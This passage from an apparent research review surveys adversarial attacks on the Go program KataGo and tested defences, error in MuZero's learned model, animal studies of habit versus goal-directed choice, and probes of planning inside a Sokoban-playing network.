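The adversary also won some games against two other superhuman programs it had never trained against, 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Even the best human players almost never beat either program. The Go expert learned the attack from the adversary's game records and used it without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program on a public server, and also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat any opponent.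 He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits as well. Other people have since repeated the attack against several programs.

### How a large search can miss a capture

KataGo's search uses the exact rules of Go, so it never predicts an impossible position, and the errors come from the network. In games that the adversary won, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed just one move before the capture. Until the search gets close to the capture, the network rates nearly every position as a win for KataGo, whatever KataGo plays.

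When all moves have about the same estimated value, the search formula divides visits roughly in proportion to the priors. Suppose the capture requires four more moves by the attacker, the program's own moves in between don't affect the outcome, and the network gives each of the attacker's moves a prior of 10%. About one visit in 10,000 (0.1⁴) will follow the whole sequence. If each prior is 2%, only about one visit in six million will, so a search with a million visits would probably miss the capture.

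The network learned its value and prior outputs from self-play games in which rings are very rare. As a result, the value makes the ring look safe, and the prior makes the search unlikely to try the moves that would capture it.

The final adversary's traps fit this account. When KataGo searched with ten million visits, its last chance to win came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 moves in the earlier games. Each extra move by the attacker multiplies the share of visits that reach the capture by that move's prior probability, so a slightly longer trap can defeat a much larger search.

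### Three defences

Wang and colleagues first posted their work in late 2022, and that December Wu changed KataGo's training so that about 0.08% of its self-play games started from hand-picked ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9% of games against a new network without search, and none of 50 games against the same network with 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new network, it won 47% of games against that network with 4,096 visits.

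In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, including later versions of KataGo's own defence. They trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table includes the earlier result for the May 2023 network.

| Program | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
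| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
| Program with a transformer network | – | 78% at 65,536 |

KataGo became much better at resisting attacks included in its training, but it remained vulnerable to new ones. Wu added positions from the two adversaries that had beaten the December 2023 network, and one adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3% against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. Training this adversary took 9% as much computation in total as training KataGo.

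The win rates in the first three rows don't show that KataGo became easier to beat, because the adversaries differ in strength. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the 27% won by the adversary trained against the December 2023 network itself. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks that the KataGo project began releasing in May 2024.

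They also found a weakness that does not involve rings. In the "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, and much less often at higher visits.

The second defence trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained on games against the latest adversary (18%) and against itself (82%), and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo won most of its games against each adversary it had trained against, but the last adversary, which it had not met in training, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. Two further adversaries, trained without access to the intermediate versions, won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and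 5% at 4,096.

The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo and the other programs known to be vulnerable almost certainly all use convolutional networks, and a shared weakness in these networks might explain why the attack transfers between programs. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch by self-play until it reached the level of top human professionals with a large search. A cyclic adversary trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had not trained against a transformer, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The transformer also misjudged a ring on an 11×11 board, where information has less distance to travel through the network, so too few layers is also an unlikely explanation.

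Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only copies of itself rarely has the mistake exploited, because the copies also treat rings as safe. The rings in the different attacks vary in size, location and the shape of the stones inside, but a person who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against them all. KataGo's defences did not generalise in this way, even after training on many examples.

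### A learned model away from familiar behaviour

MuZero searches with a learned model, which adds another source of error. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how this error depends on the behaviour the model has to predict. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

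They started from states that the trained agents actually reached, took a fixed sequence of actions, and compared the real total of discounted rewards with the total that MuZero's model predicted:

error = |Σ γᵏ r_k − Σ γᵏ r̂_k|

Here r_k is the real reward at step k, r̂_k is the predicted reward, and the sums run over the steps of the sequence. Cart Pole gives one point for every step the pole stays up. Ignoring the discount, if a model predicts eight points for a sequence of eight actions but the pole falls after five, the error is 3.

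The predictions were almost exact over a step or two of the agents' own behaviour and got worse over longer sequences. He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three environments, the error grew as the sequences became less likely.

This limits how much a search can improve on what the agent already does. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training made large errors in predicting the returns of the better policies that the same agents learned later. A search that uses such a model may find a better policy but not rate it as better. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the predictions covered only five steps.

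He and colleagues also directly tested how useful the model was for search. They replaced MuZero's value network with random continuations played out in the model, so the search relied on the model's reward predictions. They then replaced the learned prior with one that gives every action the same probability. Search with the learned model still worked somewhat in Cart Pole, though much worse than with the real simulator, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the learned prior, search with enough simulations did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

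The learned prior evidently helps by keeping the search among actions that the model predicts well. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues confirmed that the model made smaller errors on the continuations searched under the learned prior than under a uniform one. This fits Hamrick and colleagues' finding that MuZero did much worse with breadth-first search, which ignores the prior.

All three environments are simple, and the agent's actions were unfamiliar but the rules stayed the same. The test also left out the value network, which might compensate for some of the model's errors. The test therefore shows how the model degrades, but doesn't measure how the complete program would perform in a new environment.

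### More search or better estimates

The Go results give some support to the view that unfamiliar positions require search. The network without search did worst against the cyclic attack, and 32 visits were enough to stop the passing trick. Two adversaries won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but more search nearly eliminated their wins. A reader of *Beyond the Board*, an article on the defences, suggests that some of these attacks delay the collapse until it is too many moves away for the network to detect. A few thousand visits may be enough to search past such a delay.

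Against the strongest cyclic attacks, however, extra search helped less than it does in ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues found that a program needed more additional search to beat these adversaries than to beat a copy of itself whose search stayed fixed. Search can correct a wrong estimate only if it reaches the end of the game, or positions that the network evaluates correctly, often enough to change the averages. The end of the game is two passes away in the passing trick, but in the cyclic attack it may lie behind several moves that the prior makes the search unlikely to try.

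The prior therefore helps MuZero by steering its search away from actions whose results the model predicts badly, but it hurts KataGo, whose model is exact, by steering the search away from the moves that would reveal the mistake. Giving every move the same prior wouldn't solve the problem in Go. With 200 legal moves per turn, a given sequence of four attacking moves would get about one visit in 1.6 billion, even if the program's own replies didn't matter.

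These experiments show that explicit estimates of return and a large search don't guarantee near-optimal play in positions unlike those in training. In the positions searched with a billion visits, KataGo turned a won game into a lost one, the largest regret possible in a single move. The experiments don't show that a controller without estimates of return would do better. KataGo's policy lost every game when it played without search, but it had learned from the same self-play games and from searches that used the same mistaken value estimates.

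A player with an accurate estimate would need much less search here. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can defend against all of these attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties. Amateurs examine far fewer continuations than KataGo does, but they can see that a ring is in danger because what they know about liberties and capture applies to a group of any shape.

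## Changing what an outcome is worth: habits and goal-directed action in animals

Psychologists can't switch off search or read a value output in a rat, as experimenters can in KataGo, so they change what an outcome is worth to the animal and see whether its next choice changes. A rat that presses a lever because it expects food should press less once the food has become repulsive, while a rat that presses only because it has learned to press in that cage should keep pressing.

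### Making the food repulsive

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reported the first results of this kind. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food, and they also received a second type that didn't depend on pressing. The experimenters then used illness to give half the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the other half, the controls, an aversion to the second food. When the rats could press the lever again, but no longer got food for it, those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the controls.

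The control group is needed because illness alone might make a rat sluggish. Both groups had been ill and had come to dislike a food, so the difference between them must come from which food it was. A later test, in which pressing earned food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The test has to run without food because a rat could otherwise learn from its new experience that pressing has become a bad idea. Suppose a rat has no model and updates a single stored value for the lever by Q-learning:

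Q ← Q + 0.1 × (reward − Q)

If every press used to earn a pellet worth 1, the stored value is close to 1. If the pellet is now worth −1 and every press still delivers one, the stored value after n presses is −1 + 2 × 0.9ⁿ, which is negative after seven presses. This rat would soon stop pressing without ever looking ahead. When no pellets arrive, the stored value falls as 0.9ⁿ in both groups, so the rats with an aversion to their pellets should press no less than the controls.

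The rat has never pressed the lever and received a repulsive pellet. To press less from the start, it has to combine two things it learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that the pellets are now repulsive.

Raising an outcome's worth has a similar effect. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes an experiment in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for either water or a salt solution. When the experimenters later deprived both groups of salt, the rats that had worked for the solution pressed more than the others, even though the lever now produced nothing. They had learned that the liquid was salty even though they didn't need salt at the time.

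### How training changes the result

In 1982, Adams compared rats that had earned food with 100 lever presses and rats that had earned it with 500. An aversion to the food reduced pressing in the first group but not in the second. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it depends on the current worth of its outcome and on the animal's knowledge that the action produces it, and a habit if it persists regardless. To test whether behaviour depends on that knowledge, experimenters start giving the food whether or not the animal presses. A goal-directed animal then presses less.

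Long training produces habits less consistently than textbooks suggest. Colwill and Rescorla (1985) reported the opposite result in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. Dickinson argued in the same year that habits form because a well-trained rat presses at a steady rate and so no longer experiences that pressing more brings more food, not because of the number of presses. He found that even brief training produces habits if the link between the rate of pressing and the rate of food is weak.

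The link between pressing and reward depends on the reward schedule. If each press has a one in ten chance of producing a pellet, a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as many pellets. But if the lever delivers a pellet only for the first press after each minute has passed, a rat gets about one pellet a minute whether it presses 10 times or 20. Dolan and Dayan note that long training on the second kind of schedule, with one action and one outcome, promotes habits.

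### Damage that removes one kind of control

Damage to certain brain regions changes the result of the test, in opposite directions depending on the region. Two of these regions are in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives input from the cortex, and two are neighbouring parts of the rat's frontal cortex. The table summarises the pattern in Dolan and Dayan's review.

| Damaged region | Pressing after short training | Pressing after long training |
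|---|---|---|
| None | Depends on the food's worth | Habitual |
| Dorsomedial striatum | Habitual | Habitual |
| Prelimbic cortex | Habitual | Habitual |
| Dorsolateral striatum | Depends on the food's worth | Depends on the food's worth |
| Infralimbic cortex | Depends on the food's worth | Depends on the food's worth |

A rat with damage to the dorsolateral striatum still adjusts its pressing when the outcome's value changes, even after training that would make an intact rat's pressing habitual. This is good evidence that two systems can control the same action, and that the goal-directed one still works after a habit has formed. Damage to the prelimbic cortex before training prevents goal-directed pressing, but damage after training leaves it intact, so the region seems necessary for learning what the lever does but not for using that knowledge.

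The habit system might store an estimate of the amount of food that pressing brings, or only a tendency to press, and the lesions don't show which.

### Habits as stored values

The usual computational account models goal-directed control and habit as two systems from reinforcement learning. In goal-directed control, the animal searches with a model and evaluates each outcome by what it is worth to the animal now. A habit relies on a stored action value like the Q above. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, compare a person who knows that turning left leads to Cedar Street with one who has learned only that turning left is good.

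The account explains devaluation. When the pellet's worth drops from 1 to −1, the value of pressing computed with a model drops with it immediately, while the stored value stays near 1 until the rat presses and experiences the result. On this reading, both systems choose by estimated return, but the habit system's estimate is out of date.

### Habits without values

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed a different account in 2019. In their model, a habit is a strength H for each action in each situation, and it grows through repetition alone. The rule for the chosen action is

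H ← H + 0.1 × (1 − H)

and the strengths of the other actions shrink towards 0 by the same fraction. Reward doesn't appear in the rule. It affects habits only indirectly, because a separate goal-directed system chooses rewarding actions and so causes the animal to repeat them.

If every press earns a pellet worth 1, H and Q follow the same curve, starting at 0 and reaching 0.88 after 20 presses and 0.99 after 50. Q estimates the reward a press will bring, while H tracks how regularly the rat has pressed. If the pellets were worth 5, Q would approach 5 and H would still approach 1.

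The devaluation test can't distinguish these accounts because poisoning the food in a separate session changes neither number.

| Change made by the experimenter | Choice by a model | Choice by stored value | Choice by repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food becomes repulsive, and the test has no food | Less pressing | No change | No change |
| Food becomes repulsive, and pressing still delivers it | Less pressing from the first press | Less pressing after several presses | No change |
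| Many extra presses in training for the same reward | No change | No change once the value is accurate | Stronger tendency to press |

The last column describes the habit system by itself. A whole animal would also have the goal-directed system, which would notice the repulsive food.

An animal that presses less in the first row has evaluated the outcome when choosing, though perhaps only crudely. A rat that simply avoids any lever that brings a repulsive food to mind would also press less. An animal that keeps pressing may have an out-of-date estimate of return or none at all, so insensitivity to devaluation doesn't prove that it lacks an estimate.

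### Varying reward and repetition separately

The two-step task is the best-known attempt to detect stored values in people. A person first chooses left or right. Left leads to a green screen 80% of the time and to a yellow one otherwise, and right does the reverse. The person then makes a second choice on that screen, which wins or loses with odds that drift over the session. Suppose someone chooses left, lands on the yellow screen, and wins. Someone who plans should choose right next time, because right usually leads to yellow, while someone who only raises the value of the action they took should choose left again.

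People do some of each. A habit formed only by repetition would also favour left, but equally after a win or a loss, so the effect of winning suggests a stored value.

Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine objected that people might plan whole sequences, such as "left, then left", and carry them out without attending to the screen in between. With only two possible endings, win or lose, such a planner behaves much like someone with stored values. Morris and Cushman removed this ambiguity by using payoffs from −5 to 5. People still became more likely to repeat a first choice after a good payoff, whichever screen it had led to, and they also showed signs of using sequences. So people seem both to store values for single actions and to combine actions into sequences.

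That doesn't establish that habits consist of stored values. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, point out that the odds in this task change constantly, which is thought to hinder habit formation. They designed an experiment in which some options paid more than others and, independently of pay, participants had more opportunities to choose some options. After several days of training, 213 people favoured the options that had paid more and, even allowing for the difference in pay, those they had chosen more often in training. Their ratings of how much they liked the options depended on pay but not on how often they had chosen them, as we'd expect if repetition strengthens an action without raising its value.

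Repetition had a modest effect. In a second task with no rewards, it weakly influenced choices and did not affect response times. The planned model comparison favoured a model of learning from reward alone for 159 of the 213 people, and one combining reward and repetition for 18. Another model that Nebe and colleagues tried afterwards reversed this result for nearly everyone, so the estimated contribution of repetition depends heavily on the choice of model.

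### Mice that adjust their behaviour directly

Another approach is to test which learning rule fits the way animals learn. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, trained thirsty mice that had never done a task. The mice heard a half-second tone and received sweetened water one second after it ended, whatever they did. Over about 800 trials, they collected the water sooner, partly by licking in advance and partly by reacting faster when it came.

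Coddington and colleagues fitted two simple models with the same number of adjustable parameters to each of nine mice. One learned how much reward to expect and acted on that estimate. The other, a policy-gradient method of the REINFORCE type, fitted significantly better.

They then built a more detailed policy learner to explain the role of dopamine, a chemical messenger. Many neuroscientists believe dopamine carries a reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. A critic sends the same kind of signal to an actor. In the detailed model, dopamine instead sets how much the animal learns from each trial, and a different signal determines the direction of the change. The model performed worse when they changed it so that dopamine carried the error. The size of a mouse's dopamine response to water in the first 100 trials also predicted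 how quickly it would collect water hundreds of trials later, but not how strongly its dopamine would come to respond to the tone. If the mice were learning values, we would expect the early response to predict the response to the tone, which is supposed to reflect the tone's learned value.

However, the detailed model still uses a prediction. Its error signal is the difference between how quickly the mouse collected the water and a measure of its expected performance. That expectation is about speed rather than future reward, but it serves the same function as a critic's estimate. The mice also had no options to compare, since the water came anyway. The experiment is therefore evidence about how mice learn to time an action, but it provides little evidence about how a trained animal chooses between a good outcome and a better one.

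### A dopamine signal for unexpected actions

If habits grow by repetition, the brain needs a signal for how unexpected an action was (the term 1 − H in the rule above). Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found such a signal in mice that learned to go to a left or right port depending on whether they heard mostly low or mostly high tones.

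The experimenters measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum. In the ventral striatum, dopamine behaved like a reward prediction error. It rose when the mouse got water, and its response to the sound grew as the mouse learned. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording. This response shrank with learning, as expected if it reflects how unexpected the movement is. It was also smaller when the mouse had just made the same choice after the same sound, and it grew again when the experimenters replaced a familiar sound with white noise, though the movement itself was familiar. An unexpectedly large or small reward did not significantly change it.

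Stimulating dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made a choice made them more likely to repeat that choice when they heard the same sound. The same stimulation in the ventral striatum had no such effect. Mice without dopamine input to the tail learned more slowly and never became as accurate.

In simulations, this signal couldn't teach a task by itself, because it reinforced wrong choices as readily as right ones. The reward prediction error first has to make the right choice more frequent, and repetition then consolidates it. Estimates of return would therefore help to train the habit without being part of it, like a critic that is discarded after training. In trained mice, silencing the tail of the striatum impaired performance, but silencing the dorsomedial striatum, which supports goal-directed pressing, did not.

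The experiment shows that the brain can strengthen actions without regard to their value, and that mice need this mechanism to learn the task well. It doesn't rule out stored values elsewhere in the habit system. It also didn't include a devaluation test, which would show whether the mice keep making the consolidated choices when the water is worth less to them.

### Value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex

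Goal-directed choice should need an up-to-date estimate of each option's value, and recordings seem to locate one in the orbitofrontal cortex, just behind the eyes. When monkeys choose between two juices, some cells there respond according to the value of one of the offers, and others according to the value of the juice chosen. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, also describes cells that respond to a smell associated with a juice, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill. An experimenter could thus decode the current value of the options from these cells.

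Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, propose that no part of the brain represents value. They accept that the activity of many neurons varies with value as researchers estimate it in particular tasks, but they doubt that any neurons have the function of encoding it. They argue partly that the economic concept of value limits what anyone can learn about its basis in the brain. Economists infer value from choices, and many treat it as a convenient description of consistent choices that needn't correspond to any quantity in the mind, as Walasek and Brown (2023) explain in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*.

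Cells that encode something else could also correlate with value, like the corridor robot's location units. Barack describes a theory in which the orbitofrontal cortex represents the state of the task, such as which rule currently applies, with value as at most one component. Some cells there do encode rules. Monkeys with damage to the region are as good as healthy monkeys at learning which objects bring food, which is surprising if the region stores the objects' values.

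But monkeys with this damage fail the devaluation test. After eating their fill of a preferred food, they tend to keep choosing the object paired with it, while healthy monkeys switch to the other object. Temporarily silencing the rear part of the region while a monkey eats its fill impairs the later choice, but silencing it afterwards doesn't. Silencing the front part impairs the choice only when done afterwards. The rear part therefore seems necessary for updating what a food is worth, and the front part for using the updated value to choose.

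Electrically stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex is the closest equivalent to altering an estimate and seeing whether the choice follows. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, offered monkeys two juices one after the other, in varying amounts. In their earlier work, currents of 25 microamps or more had shifted the monkeys' preferences, and they attribute this shift to changed activity in cells that encode offer values. Here they used only 5 to 15 microamps. A current during the second offer, when the monkey could compare the two, made its choices less consistent without changing how much of one juice it would accept in place of the other. The same current during the first offer had no such effect. They conclude that the orbitofrontal cortex helps to compare values as well as representing them.

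This is hard to reconcile with the view that the signals merely accompany choice. Changing only one option's estimate would settle the question, but an electric current affects all the cells near the electrode, including any that encode states or rules.

Results from rodents are mixed. Mice with a silenced orbitofrontal cortex repeated their previous choice or kept licking on one side, as if acting from habits that don't depend on values. However, *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports no effect on such choice from silencing one part of the region. Miller, Botvinick and Brody argue in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* that the region's value signals are used for learning. If they are right, rodents have an estimate of value that researchers can decode, but the animals use it to learn from outcomes rather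 than to pick their next action.

Some researchers still defend a role for value in the orbitofrontal cortex. In the same special issue as Hayden and Niv's article, Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, described the region as a "value-making neural network". Knudsen and Wallis, in *Taking stock of value in the orbitofrontal cortex*, point to people with damage there, who have trouble making decisions while their other mental abilities are spared. Barack reports that Knudsen and Wallis also suggest a partial reconciliation, in which the region sets or updates the values of task states.

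The sceptics have a much stronger case against a single universal scale of value than against the idea that animals evaluate outcomes at all. A rat that stops pressing a lever for poisoned food has taken the food's value into account, whether or not some group of neurons encodes that value on a scale that also covers water and warmth.

### When evaluating outcomes pays

If an animal can do both, it needs some way to decide which system to follow. An earlier account by Niv, Nathaniel Daw and Peter Dayan, published in 2005, assumes that habits are stored values. It proposes that the brain tracks how uncertain each system's estimates are and follows the more certain system.

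Early in training, planning with a model makes better use of limited experience than relying on a stored value. Once a rat knows that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are good, it can work out that pressing the lever is good. A stored value has to spread back from the food to the lever over many repetitions, like the 8 points spreading along the corridor. Later, the stored value becomes accurate, while planning is still prone to errors because it involves searching a tree of possible futures and taking shortcuts.

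Suppose that after n trials the error in the stored value has a variance of 4/n, and the error in the planned value has a variance of 1/n + 0.05, where the 0.05 comes from planning itself. Planning is then more reliable for the first 60 trials, and the stored value is more reliable after that. If the action is a single step from the food, so that planning adds only 0.01, the switch comes after 300 trials. This fits a pattern that Daw, Niv and Dayan set out to explain. After long training, rats may keep pressing the lever as much as before when the food loses its worth, but still visit the food tray less. In their model, giving rats two levers that earn two different foods also delays the switch, because the animal has more values to learn from the same amount of experience.

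The certainty of a stored value depends on its training, and becoming ill in another cage does not reduce that certainty. The habit system therefore stays in control even when its estimate has become wrong. While conditions stay the same, the animal loses little by relying on habit, and it saves the time and effort of planning. The animal incurs regret when an outcome's worth changes or an action stops producing the outcome, and those are the cases in which evaluating outcomes at the moment of choice helps.

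This rule can't work in Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's model, because habits there make no predictions that could be more or less certain. Instead, the goal-directed system loses influence when actions have little effect on outcomes, which matches Dickinson's explanation of why steady pressing becomes habitual.

### The difficulty of producing habits in people

People have habits, but experimenters have struggled to create them. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had trained for longer kept pressing a button for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while people with little training pressed less. Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, say that this is the only demonstration of its kind in people and that several attempts to replicate it have failed. *Investigating habits in humans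 with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) also found that extra repetition didn't make behaviour more habitual, although participants said it felt more automatic.

Gera and colleagues suspected that a few hours in a laboratory are too short and artificial, so they moved the experiment to a phone app. Players could land on a planet at any hour and dig for gold worth real money. Each visit took under ten seconds and cost a little gold. On the third day for one group and the tenth for two others, players got a message that their warehouse was full and any more gold they found that day would be worthless. Compared with the day before, visits fell by about 88% in the group with short training, and by 77% and 72% in the groups with long training.

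The difference between short and long training is statistically reliable, but even the long-trained players mostly stopped visiting, so their visits were largely goal-directed. When Gera and colleagues instead scored how far each person adapted, the scores averaged 0.47 after short training and 0.45 after long training, which is no real difference. But the distribution of scores suggested that long training had produced a habitual subgroup alongside a goal-directed one.

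Different tests of habit may not measure the same thing. Nebe and colleagues gave the same people six such tests, including two devaluation tests, a two-step task and their own repetition tasks. Scores on one test barely predicted scores on another, and the highest correlation between tests, for response times, was 0.20. Insensitivity to devaluation and reliance on stored values in the two-step task therefore can't be treated as signs of one trait.

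Habits appear more reliably under time pressure. Nebe and colleagues cite evidence that people can't override a habitual response if they have to act within about 600 milliseconds. A slower test gives the goal-directed system time to override the habit, which may be why ordinary devaluation tests find so few habits in people.

Motivation can also determine the result. Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025), in *Motivational control of habits*, had 41 people learn which shapes went with which currencies and which buttons earned them. Seeing a shape then made people press the button for the same currency, even though they had never practised that shape and button together. Some researchers regard such responses to cues as habitual, partly because they often survive devaluation. In this experiment, they disappeared once the experimenters announced that the currency had become worthless.

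An earlier study by two of the same researchers devalued lemonade by making it taste bad. The cue for lemonade stopped prompting responses when people would have to drink it straight after the test, but not when they could drink it later. Eder and colleagues attribute this to the effort of suppressing a response, which people make only when the outcome is bad enough and near enough to justify it. An animal that keeps pressing for food it no longer wants may therefore have evaluated the food and still not found stopping worth the effort.

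## Looking inside trained policies for estimates of return

An experimenter can read any internal number in a trained network and change that number alone, whereas an electric current in a monkey's brain affects every cell near the electrode. This should let researchers test whether a policy that runs without its critic still contains an estimate of return, and whether it uses that estimate to choose actions. Each step of such a test has been carried out in at least one network, but mostly for planned moves and not for return.

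### Fitting a probe and altering what it reads

A linear probe predicts the return as w · h + b, where h is the policy's internal activity at a given step and w holds one weight for each internal unit. The probe may predict well even on data it wasn't fitted to because the return is easy to read from the input. In the puzzle game Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes onto targets, the number of boxes already in place is visible and partly predicts the remaining reward. The experimenter therefore fits the same kind of probe to the raw input. If that probe does equally well, as it would for the corridor robot with one input unit per square, the network need not have computed an estimate of return.

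A probe may predict return even from a network with random parameters, because the network combines its inputs in many ways and some of those combinations may be useful. Fitting a probe to an untrained copy shows how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the network's design. Accuracy above both comparisons is evidence that training produced the estimate.

Even if a probe can decode expected return from a network's activity, the policy might not use that information. To test this, the experimenter adds a multiple of the probe's weights to the activity (h + αw), which raises the decoded return, and runs the rest of the network to see whether the action changes. Adding a random vector of the same length shows whether any disturbance of that size would have changed the action.

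A policy that relies on estimates of return could act the same when an experimenter uses a probe to change its estimate of V, because raising every action's value equally doesn't change which is largest. The experimenter needs a separate probe for each action, and has to make the corridor robot go left sometimes to measure the return from going left. At square 2, where Q is 1.5 for left and 2 for right, raising the estimate for left by 0.4 should leave the robot going right, and raising it by 0.6 should make it go left.

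Every policy network also computes a score for each action just before choosing, and raising the score for left always makes left more likely, whether the score estimates return or is only a preference. A preference for right can be equally strong at square 3, where going right is worth 4, and at square 4, where it is worth 8, but an estimate of return has to differ between them.

### A plan inside a Sokoban player

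The best-studied case is a Sokoban-playing network that Arthur Guez and colleagues designed in 2019. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. It can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network has three layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network learns by an actor-critic method and is given no model of the game.

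Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planned moves inside such a network. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto a given square, and another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe's input was only the 32 numbers for its own square, so it had 160 weights. On levels outside the fitting data, these probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Adding the neighbouring squares to the input barely helped them, although it helped the raw-board probes considerably. The network therefore stores its planned moves for a square at that square.

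Over the whole board, the probes' outputs usually join into routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with a gap. Bush and colleagues watched these routes form during the first few moves of a level. Some grew forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets, several at a time, and the network replaced routes that ran into an obstacle. This resembles bidirectional search, which examines far fewer sequences than a single forward search. With three options per step and a solution ten steps away, a forward search may have to examine 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, while two searches that meet in the middle examine about 2 × 3⁵ = 486.

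The agent's plan improves when the network has more time to compute. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra passes, and the decoded plan matched the agent's later moves better over those passes. Among versions of the network saved during training, those whose plans the probes could read more accurately solved more additional levels when given the extra steps. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a network of this type gains extra time on its own by walking in circles at the start of a level, and that training encourages this behavior.

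To test whether the agent follows the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in per cent over 200 levels where the agent had two routes to walk and 200 where a box had two routes to a target.

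| Layer altered | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The size of the advantage is uncertain because the random vectors' results varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 points. But the probe vectors did better in every comparison. The experimenters also marked only the beginning of the long route, so the agent had to work out most of it itself.

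This is strong evidence that a network trained without a model can plan, but a plan is not an estimate of return. The usual rewards in Sokoban are −0.1 for each step, 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level. A plan that solves a new four-box level in 40 steps therefore has an undiscounted return of 4 + 10 − 4 = 10. An observer can calculate this from the plan and the rewards, but the agent can carry out the plan without calculating it internally.

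### Scores that resemble action values

The network might still use something like a return to choose between routes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) works out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Of that network's 96 channels, or sets of internal numbers, 59 directly record planned moves. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from there. Erasing what the 59 channels carried over from one step to the next reduced the share of solved levels by 58%, compared with 11% for the other 37.

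Changing the channels also controlled the agent better than changing the directions that probes found. It redirected 86% of box moves, compared with 83% for the probes, and 53% of the agent's own moves, compared with 21%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also put weight on channels that only correlate with the plan. So if an intervention along a probe's direction fails, the network may still use the quantity but represent it along a slightly different direction.

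The network's fixed weights extend a route by copying a planned push from one square to the next. Targets contribute positive numbers, and walls contribute negative numbers that spread back along a route and cancel it. When two routes need the same square, the one with the larger number suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues compare these numbers to a Q-function because each number is tied to a square and a direction, and the network picks the direction with the largest number.

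However, the numbers don't include the penalty for each step. The network normally prefers short routes only because they connect a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues set up a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and started the network with all but two squares of each route already drawn. It chose the longer route, although the six extra pushes lose 0.6 points. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter.

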